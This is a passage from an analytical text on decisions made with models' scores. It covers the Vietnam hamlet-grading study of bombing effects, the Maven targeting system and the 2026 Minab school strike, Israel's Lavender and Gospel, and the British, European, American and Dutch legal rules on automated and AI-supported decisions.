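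Comparing bombed hamlets with others cannot settle this, because the military bombed places where it believed insurgents were active. Dell and Querubin instead used the rounding of the scores. In a simplified case where a hamlet's letter depended on one score, a hamlet at 2.49 would get a D and one at 2.51 a C. A gap of 0.02 is almost no evidence of a difference in security, since it could come from a slightly different guess by one of the officers in the survey. Advisers could not deliberately push a hamlet over the line, because they did not know the probabilities and the computer never printed the unrounded score. On average, hamlets just above and just below the line should therefore be alike in everything except the letter that planners saw. If more bombs then fall on hamlets just below the line, and more insurgents later appear there, the bombing is the likely cause.

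The actual comparison was more complicated because each hamlet had 19 topic scores. The researchers measured how far these scores were from the nearest point where different rounding would have changed the hamlet's final letter. They took the answers from computer tapes that had survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM, and found the probability tables in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair, an army base. Using the answers and tables, they could reproduce every rounded score. The main analysis covers about 12,200 hamlets, each counted once.

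Two checks support the comparison. First, the researchers compared 43 characteristics, measured in the quarter before the grade, of hamlets just above and just below the lines. Only two clearly differed, about as many as chance would produce. Second, during the 1969 trial, when the computer calculated grades but the military did not circulate them, a lower grade had no effect on later bombing.

Once planners received the grades, hamlets that scored just below a line were bombed more than those just above it. In the following quarter, hamlets had a strike near their inhabited area in 28 per cent of months on average, and scoring just below a line raised that share by 5.4 percentage points. The table gives the approximate monthly chance of a strike for hamlets close to each line.

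| Line between | Share of the sample | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35% | 5% | 10% |
| B and C | 46% | 25% | 30% |
| C and D | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| D and E | 3% | 55% | 75% |

Villages just above and just below the line between C and D, used in the earlier example, did not differ in how much they were bombed. Their security did not diverge either, which suggests that bombing, rather than some other response to a lower letter, caused the differences in security at the other lines.

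### The effects on the insurgency and on civic life

The next table shows the estimated effect of going from no strikes to the average level, which was a strike in 26 per cent of the months before the Americans withdrew.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
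| Armed insurgents present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Insurgents attacked local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collected taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
| Children had access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

Bombing therefore strengthened the insurgency and weakened the local government that the United States was trying to build. The researchers found no significant effect on hamlet populations, although some strategists had hoped that bombing would drive villagers into cities, where the government had more control.

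The direction of these effects is better established than their size. The estimate for guerrilla squads has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 percentage points, and the results for attacks and civic groups fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The estimates are also scaled up from much smaller differences. Over the whole period, a score just below a line raised the share of months with strikes by 4.4 points and the chance of an active guerrilla squad by about 4.5 points. The 27-point estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the bombing.

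Strikes also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further strikes more likely. Part of the drop in score may have been automatic, because the questionnaire asked about deaths and property damage caused by friendly forces as well as by the enemy. But the insurgency itself also appears to have grown, whereas in the earlier patrol example only recorded crime rose.

Checking the grades' accuracy would not have revealed this harm. Dell and Querubin report that large changes in the score closely followed changes in security, so the grades described conditions fairly well. Suppose guerrilla squads are active in 60 of 100 D hamlets and 30 of 100 C hamlets. Planners bomb more of the D hamlets, and as a result squads form in ten more of them. The grade now separates the two groups better, with squads in 70 D hamlets and 30 C hamlets, and an evaluator who tested only its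 accuracy would record an improvement. As with the hypothetical radiotherapy model, the decisions that followed the prediction helped to make it come true.

### Objections to the study

Most of the outcomes come from the same questionnaire as the grades. Advisers might have reported more insurgents near bombed hamlets to justify the strikes, or fewer to show the strikes had worked. The researchers therefore looked at other records. Separately collected military data suggest that American battalions operated more often near the bombed hamlets over the course of the war. In surveys by South Vietnamese interviewers, residents of hamlets just below a line reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police as less effective. Biased reporting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the surveys covered far fewer hamlets.

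Bombing probably added to the number of insurgents rather than just moving them from one place to another. Guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so a new squad had probably not come from elsewhere. The researchers found little effect on neighbouring villages, and the effects they did find mostly suggested that security fell there too.

The measure of bombing is imprecise. The questionnaire combined air strikes with artillery fire and recorded them for the whole village, although each hamlet had its own grade. Dell and Querubin attribute the effect mainly to aircraft because a lower grade did not immediately change where ground troops operated. They add that their argument about heavy firepower would hold even if artillery contributed.

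The results apply only to places that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. They do not cover strikes on important targets about which planners had detailed intelligence, because planners would have bombed those whatever their grade. More than four-fifths of the sample also lay near the boundaries between grades A, B and C, where hamlets were relatively secure. Evidence from other wars is mixed. A study of Chechnya found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled.

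A second comparison in Vietnam gave a similar result. The US Marines, who commanded the northernmost region, put small units in villages and gave more attention to development projects, while the army in the neighbouring region relied on firepower. Among 302 hamlets near the boundary, those on the Marines' side had fewer insurgent attacks and better schooling and health care. The two services may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison at the rounding lines.

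Neither comparison shows how the war would have gone without the HES. Commanders had a fixed quota of planned flights, so the grades may have changed where bombs fell more than how many fell. Without the grades, planners might have sent the same aircraft to other villages using even less information.

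## The Maven Smart System and the strike on a school in Minab

The US military plans many of its air strikes with the Maven Smart System, a program made by the American software company Palantir. Planners in Vietnam had a monthly letter grade for each hamlet, whereas Maven shows its users intelligence about individual vehicles and buildings and can suggest which ones to strike. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. One of the buildings they hit was a primary school in the southern town of Minab.

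### What the system does

The name "Maven" covers three kinds of software. Computer-vision models, which learn from labelled pictures, pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video and satellite images. Palantir's platform puts these detections on a map with other intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Large language models help users work through documents.

The platform is the best documented of the three. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield, identified which American unit was best placed to strike a target, and generated plans of attack, including the munitions to use.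 Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that the platform can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them. Work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes.

Accounts of the language models' role conflict. Albergotti describes Claude, Anthropic's model, as quickly scanning and summarising documents for Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Some of the disagreement may come from crediting Claude with everything Maven did. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school. The Trump administration acknowledged in a court case that it had also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to enable strikes on Iran, according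 to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*.

In a simplified example, a drone films a truck, and a vision model marks it as a possible missile launcher. The platform shows the mark beside a radar signal from the same place, which makes the identification more likely to be correct. An officer checks the evidence and nominates the truck as a target. The software lists the aircraft that could reach it, with the fuel and weapons each would need, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.

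Analysts enter fixed buildings in a database long before a war. The planners' software gets each building's location and description from that database, so no vision model has to detect it. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound in Minab would have been this kind of target.

### From drone video to the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project first trained computer-vision models to find objects in the footage. Google supplied some of the technology, but thousands of its employees protested, and in 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. Palantir became the main supplier of the software built around the models, and the programme expanded from labelling video to planning strikes.

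In February 2024 an official at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that the vision models had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Palantir won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, promised an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month of the Iran war. In July Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, although Iran was still fighting in November.

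Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Feldstein is criticising the objective, much as critics of the British liver score objected to its five-year window. A system can maximise the number of good targets even when hitting more of them will not win the war.

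### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figures on Maven's efficiency come from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Building the Tech Coalition* examines how the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, had developed and tested the system in exercises since 2020. The corps estimated that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting operation that needed roughly 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

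The saving is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the estimate came from the unit that had organised its work around Maven, and it compares exercises with a war. It also measures how much work the staff got through, not how many of their decisions were right. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to confirm that a picture shows a tank, but not to find out what a building has been used for over the past ten years.

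### Where the 60 and 84 per cent come from

After the strike on the school, many articles repeated that Maven is right about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Air Force Times describes these as the shares of objects that each correctly identifies, and adds that Maven's figure falls below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. It traces the data to a February 2024 Bloomberg report, which compared how well the software and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps recognised a tank, with the worst results in snow.

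The figures measure one step in the process, after which a person is supposed to check the result, so they are not an error rate for strikes in Iran. They were also two years old when the war began, and developers may have improved the models since. The school's place on the target list did not depend on a vision model.

Correctly identifying 60 per cent of tanks is most naturally read as recall, the share of actual tanks that the software finds. Recall does not measure how often the software mistakes something else for a tank. Suppose a camera passes over 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks. The software finds 60 of the tanks but also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 99 of them. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 60 out of 159, or about 38 per cent. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, recall would still be 60 per cent, but precision would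 be about 86 per cent.

The Pentagon has not published an error rate for soldiers and software working together under the time pressure of a real campaign, which would be the most useful figure.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school also had a website, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried in The Business Standard.

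The American target database, MIDB, still listed the building as a military site. According to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, so the note never reached commanders. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times after it became a school, but nobody corrected the entry.

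The New York Times also reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, several years after the fence went up. An image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration. The age of the imagery is therefore only part of the explanation, because anyone who checked even a seven-year-old image for signs of civilian use would probably have found them.

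The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, passed the entry to Centcom with a code that marked the building as a military target. Several later checks could have caught the mistake. Military lawyers examine Centcom's target list, and reviewers normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice an anomaly can ask for software to compare new and old images pixel by pixel, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked. US doctrine also includes an optional step, "target vetting", which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether Centcom used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

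Commanders may also have known that the data were unreliable. Officials told CNN that senior commanders had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored warnings about outdated intelligence on possible targets in Iran, and that this led directly to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

By then the Pentagon had dismantled most of its offices for preventing civilian deaths. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's orders cut their staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

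The pace of the campaign made these cuts more serious. If a specialist needs one hour to check a target, a team of ten would need about 12 working days to check 1,000 targets, and one person would need 125. Much of the list existed years before the war, so a full team could have checked some of it in advance, though nobody can tell whether they would have checked this building.

### The strike and the death toll

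Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds while classes were in session. According to Bloomberg's investigation, only a few children in the prayer room survived. Missiles also hit at least six buildings in the neighbouring military compound.

Published death tolls differ, and most come from Iranian authorities. The most detailed is the local prosecutor's final count, reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the pupils listed, 73 were boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school. A CNN report carried by the television station KEYT gives a higher figure from Iranian state media, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali,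 2026) quotes Iranian officials on the death toll.

| Origin of the count | Reported by | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor | Crust News | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media | KEYT | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials | Stewart and Ali | More than 175 | Not given separately |
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva | The Business Standard | Not given | 150 |
| Bloomberg's investigation | Erfan | More than 150 | At least 123 |

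Reuters said in its investigation that it had not independently confirmed the toll. By any of these counts, the attack was among the deadliest American strikes on civilians in decades. The senators who later demanded the findings compared it with the 1991 bombing of a shelter in Iraq, which killed more than 400 people.

### Faulty data or faulty software

Albergotti argues that the error behind the strike lay in a target list people had compiled over decades, not in AI, which many critics blamed in the first days. People had failed to notice new walls or add public information to the database, and an internet search would have turned up the school. On this view, more automation might have saved the children, because software can compare thousands of images and business listings that no team has time to review. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic check against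 services such as Google Maps, with any conflicts sent to a person for review.

Palantir offered a similar defence, telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Bloomberg, however, reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and the staff cuts. Some Centcom personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify the target.

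Both accounts can be true. Maven did not put the school on the list, and headlines saying that the Pentagon "blames AI" overstate what the articles report. But if staff believed that the software checked the data while its maker believed that the customer did, nobody was checking. A contract or training manual that stated who had to check the age of each entry would have exposed this gap. The new function shows that such a check was feasible, but does not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

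Faster planning also leaves less time to catch errors. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error. Suppose 1 per cent of the entries in a database are wrong. A staff that prepares 50 targets a day will hit a wrong building every two days on average, and can check the remaining targets after the first mistake. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit an average of ten wrong buildings on the first day, before it has had a chance to check the rest.

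Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers overall. The same may be true of military AI, but the comparison lacks evidence like the crashes per mile that operators of self-driving cars can count. A similar comparison for Maven would need the number of strikes planned with it, the share that hit something other than the intended kind of target, and the same share for strikes planned without it. The Pentagon could begin by checking how many of the first 1,000 targets had outdated entries. Lewis considers such checks after the event more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

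Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, blames the command. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and described targeting as a career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the military automated targeting when it had few people left who could tell when the result was wrong.

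### An inquiry without a published report

On 5 March 2026 Reuters reported that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible for the strike. The New York Times reported the preliminary finding about outdated data on 11 March, and a separate source confirmed it in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. President Trump had at first blamed Iran, and as late as 24 June he told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

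A general from outside Centcom led the full inquiry and submitted findings to Centcom in April. In May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). But he also said it was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent a repeat. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing.

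CNN reported the same month that the military had not ordered the intelligence review that nearly always follows a notable strike, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, gather everything known about it. One source said this was because the review could not run at the same time as the independent inquiry. Another pointed to June 2025, when the agency's assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted the president, and its director lost his job. Centcom also gave only a few officers access to the inquiry's interviews, so commanders still launching strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

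On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been almost finished for months. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released it. Nearly everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another agency or to a supplier. The outdated database entry is well established because several news organisations confirmed it with their own sources and satellite images support it. Evidence about Maven's role comes mainly from one Bloomberg investigation.

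In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission rejected the possibility that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on the base next door, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. This fits the American press reports that the missiles hit the building planners had aimed at, which they wrongly believed was military. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Crust News, it also found that failing to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department replied that the report was not credible, and the US government maintains that it never intentionally targets civilians.

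### Why nobody has had to answer for the error

The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the database entry, Centcom chose to strike, Hegseth's office cut the specialists, and Palantir provided the planning software. Each controlled only part of the process and can truthfully point to a failure elsewhere. When Bloomberg asked the intelligence agency about its database, a spokesperson referred in general terms to its analysts' thorough work.

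The supplier of a language model may know even less. Anthropic had publicly disagreed with the Pentagon over the limits it wanted on Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on a strike. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model on classified networks cannot investigate an error or confirm that the customer respects its limits.

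The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment.

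Maven probably falls outside these approval rules because it does not release weapons. A person approves the target and a missile flies to the coordinates, so Maven is formally decision support, however little time the person has. Software that helped to prepare 1,000 targets in a day would not need the approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials that a drone choosing its own target could need, even though an error in the software could kill far more people. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles cover planning software, but they are too broad to specify how old an image may be or how much time a reviewer must have. The European Union's AI law exempts military systems.

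The laws of war still require the commander to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to do so. To judge that, an investigator would need to know which checks Centcom could have made in the time available and who decided against them. The inquiry's report may include this information, but the families in Minab cannot demand to see it, whereas an Australian pensioner can at least ask for a review of a funding level.

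### Israel's Lavender and Gospel

Israel's military reportedly used related systems in Gaza after October 2023. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine described them in two investigations, based largely on accounts from anonymous intelligence officers. The Gospel recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said a check of several hundred of its results had found about 90 per cent to be correct. At that rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000. The officers also said that after the check, some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Lavender reportedly produced the label itself, whereas in Minab a person had labelled the building years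 earlier.

The Israel Defense Forces deny using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. They say the Gospel is a tool that helps analysts, who must examine each target independently. The two sides may partly be describing the same software, since a database that combines sources can also rank people. Their real disagreement is over how carefully officers checked the results. Records of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers rejected could resolve it, but the military has not published them.

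## What the law requires of officials who act on a model's output

In Bristol, in Australian home care and in the American air campaign over Iran, a model supplied the score, funding level or plan, and a person formally made the decision. Many data protection laws reserve their strongest safeguards for decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so an official's approval can remove rights that the person affected would otherwise have had.

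### When a machine decides alone

Britain changed its rules on automated decisions in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which added Article 22C to the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The article applies when an organisation makes a significant decision, one with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, without "meaningful human involvement". The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

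The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from banning automated decisions, with exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly limited and generally need the person's explicit consent or a basis in law.

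Article 22C does not apply when a model only supports an official's decision. Suppose a program recommends that a benefits office stop 200 payments. If the program stops them itself, all 200 people have the four safeguards. If an official reads every file, telephones some of the claimants and rejects 30 of the recommendations, the 170 people whose payments are stopped have none of the safeguards. This is reasonable, since a person has already checked each case. But if an official approves all 200 in an hour, spending 18 seconds on each, the office may still claim that a person decided.

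The outcome then depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement, which the Act barely explains. Organisations must consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and a minister can specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office began consulting on guidance in March 2026. An official who cannot change a result, like the delegate who signs Australian home-care decisions, could hardly meet the test. A British agency that copied that arrangement would therefore probably have to offer the safeguards.

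Police forces have a similar rule with a wide exception. They may withhold the safeguards where this is necessary to prevent crime or to protect an investigation or national security, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The intelligence services have an easier test to meet, because their decisions are exempt from the rules on automated decisions if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, even if nobody takes that opportunity.

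### The duty to make reasonable inquiries

English common law offers another way to challenge an official who trusts a score too readily. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) bases this argument on a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. The new council had little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary judged its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

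Lord Diplock, one of the judges in the House of Lords, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not informed himself adequately, because he knew of the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that the same duty applies to an official who relies on an AI recommendation. If the recommendation materially influences the decision, the official should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. An official who relies on it more heavily needs to know more.

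The argument is strongest where a score nearly determines the decision. Suppose a council refuses to help a child because an exploitation model gave a low score, and the model had recently lost its school and housing data, as Bristol's did. Whether the model still worked would matter as much to that refusal as the selection process did in Tameside. If a social worker had instead visited the family, spoken to the school and treated the score as one detail among many, the council could justify its decision without knowing the model's error rate.

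Later rulings also limit the duty. In the 2014 *Plantagenet Alliance* case, the High Court held that the authority itself decides how far to inquire. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that having the relevant information matters more when an official has wide discretion.

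The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this lenient standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at stake. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system becomes essential once an authority relies heavily on that system. Huq's approach would be less demanding for judges because it needs no new legal test, but it would catch only serious failures. An agency that had read a supplier's favourable test report might well meet the standard, even if the testing was poor.

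The duty could still change what agencies demand from suppliers. The American court in the Loomis case accepted a score produced by a secret formula, but on Huq's argument, an English official who relied heavily on such a score would need evidence that it worked. But before challenging a decision, a claimant must discover that a score played a part in it, and John Pegram needed solicitors just to confirm that he was in a police app.

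### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union regulates the systems themselves as well as the decisions officials make with them. Its AI Act of 2024 bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts for places or software that supports a human assessment of someone whom objective facts already link to a crime. A police force could not lawfully score residents' risk of offending on age, address and family background alone, but it could still use a patrol map like PredPol's.

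Many other public uses are "high-risk" and lawful only under certain conditions. They include scoring people's risk of offending or becoming a victim, decisions on public benefits, and some systems for border control and the courts. The developer must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and test accuracy. The agency must monitor the system, keep its logs and assign trained staff to oversee it. Those staff must be able to disregard or reverse an output, a power that Australian home-care assessors lost.

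Before first using most high-risk systems, a public body must also assess their effect on fundamental rights. The assessment describes how the body will use the system and how often, whom it will affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it and what the body will do if something goes wrong. If this rule had applied to Bristol, the council would have had to write down what staff should do with an exploitation score before they received one.

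The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A home-care formula of that type could therefore fall outside the Act, although Britain's Article 22C applies to automated decisions whatever the technology.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). From 2 December 2027, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), including those for law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The postponement also covers the rights assessments, but the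 ban on some crime prediction has applied since February 2025.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. This is a fair reason to delay detailed engineering rules, since a developer cannot easily prove that a system is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. It is a weaker reason to delay the rights assessments, because a police force can state whom it scores and what officers do with the result without a technical standard.

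### American rules for high-impact AI

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set rules for their use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI can meet this definition whether or not a person oversees the decision, so the definition includes decision support.

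The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, among them crime forecasts, risk scores for bail, benefit decisions and the allocation of care under public insurance. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment and monitor it afterwards;
- assess its expected benefits and possible harm, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it;
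- have a named person accept the risk by signing for it;
- train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight;
- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
- let users and the public give feedback.

These rules would have addressed several of the failures in Bristol, but their scope is narrow. They bind federal agencies, not the city police forces and county courts that use most of the American tools described earlier. They exclude systems that follow only human-written rules, so they would not cover a copy of the Australian home-care tool. The list of presumed uses includes attacks that could injure people, but the memorandum does not govern AI in national security systems, which have their own policies, such as the directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum also gives the public no enforceable rights.

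Vought argues that light rules benefit the public because unnecessary paperwork delays better and cheaper services. Small pilots that meet certain conditions are therefore exempt from the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies must publish their waivers, at least in summary, which makes them easier to challenge than an informal decision to skip a test.

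Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems concerned. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and several did not reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table covers some of the agencies in the article.

| Agency | Deployed high-impact uses | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 | Filled in every compliance field; withdrew or moved back four other uses |
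| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance |
| NASA | 1 | Had not finished its monitoring plans or independent review |
| State | 2 | Gave no information about an appeal process for either |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 | Had not met all the requirements |
| Energy | None after reclassification | Changed two uses to "not high-impact" |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services | Not updated | Published no new inventory |

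The deadline had some effect, since several agencies retired systems or at least recorded which checks were missing. But the agencies write the inventories themselves, and a completed field does not show that a test was any good. Agencies can also avoid the rules by reclassifying a system. Energy may well have been right to reclassify its two uses, which were general office assistants, but the agency that benefits from the lower category also decides whether it applies.

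The missing updates matter more. Homeland Security uses the Mobile Fortify app to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations. A partial government shutdown, which had affected the department for more than 50 days, may partly explain the delay in its updates. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration. Anex-Ries said that without such checks, agencies cannot confirm that some of their riskiest tools work.

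### The Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud

Courts have ruled against government systems without needing a law written for AI. In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which combined government records to find possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The SyRI law let agencies link 17 categories of data about residents of a chosen area. If the program found a suspicious pattern in a resident's data, the labour inspectorate could submit a "risk report" on that person, and officials could then investigate.

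Civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. They argued that a risk report was an automated decision of a kind that European data protection law generally prohibits. The government replied that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree, and that officials had to examine any discrepancy before making a decision with legal consequences.

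The Hague District Court (2020) considered whether the SyRI law respected private life, as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. It did not settle whether SyRI took automated decisions. A report could remain on file for two years, and police and prosecutors could learn of it on request, so it significantly affected someone's private life even if no penalty followed. The state had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them.

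The government had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators because people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the judges could not check the government's description of the system. They accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it to.

The concern about evasion is legitimate for some indicators. If people knew that low water use suggested an empty home, a cheat could leave a tap running. The concern is less convincing when the program compares benefit claims with tax records, because someone who learns of this check can avoid a flag only by reporting the income, which is what the government wants. The concern also does not explain why the state gave the judges no verifiable information, since an independent expert could have examined the model without publishing it.

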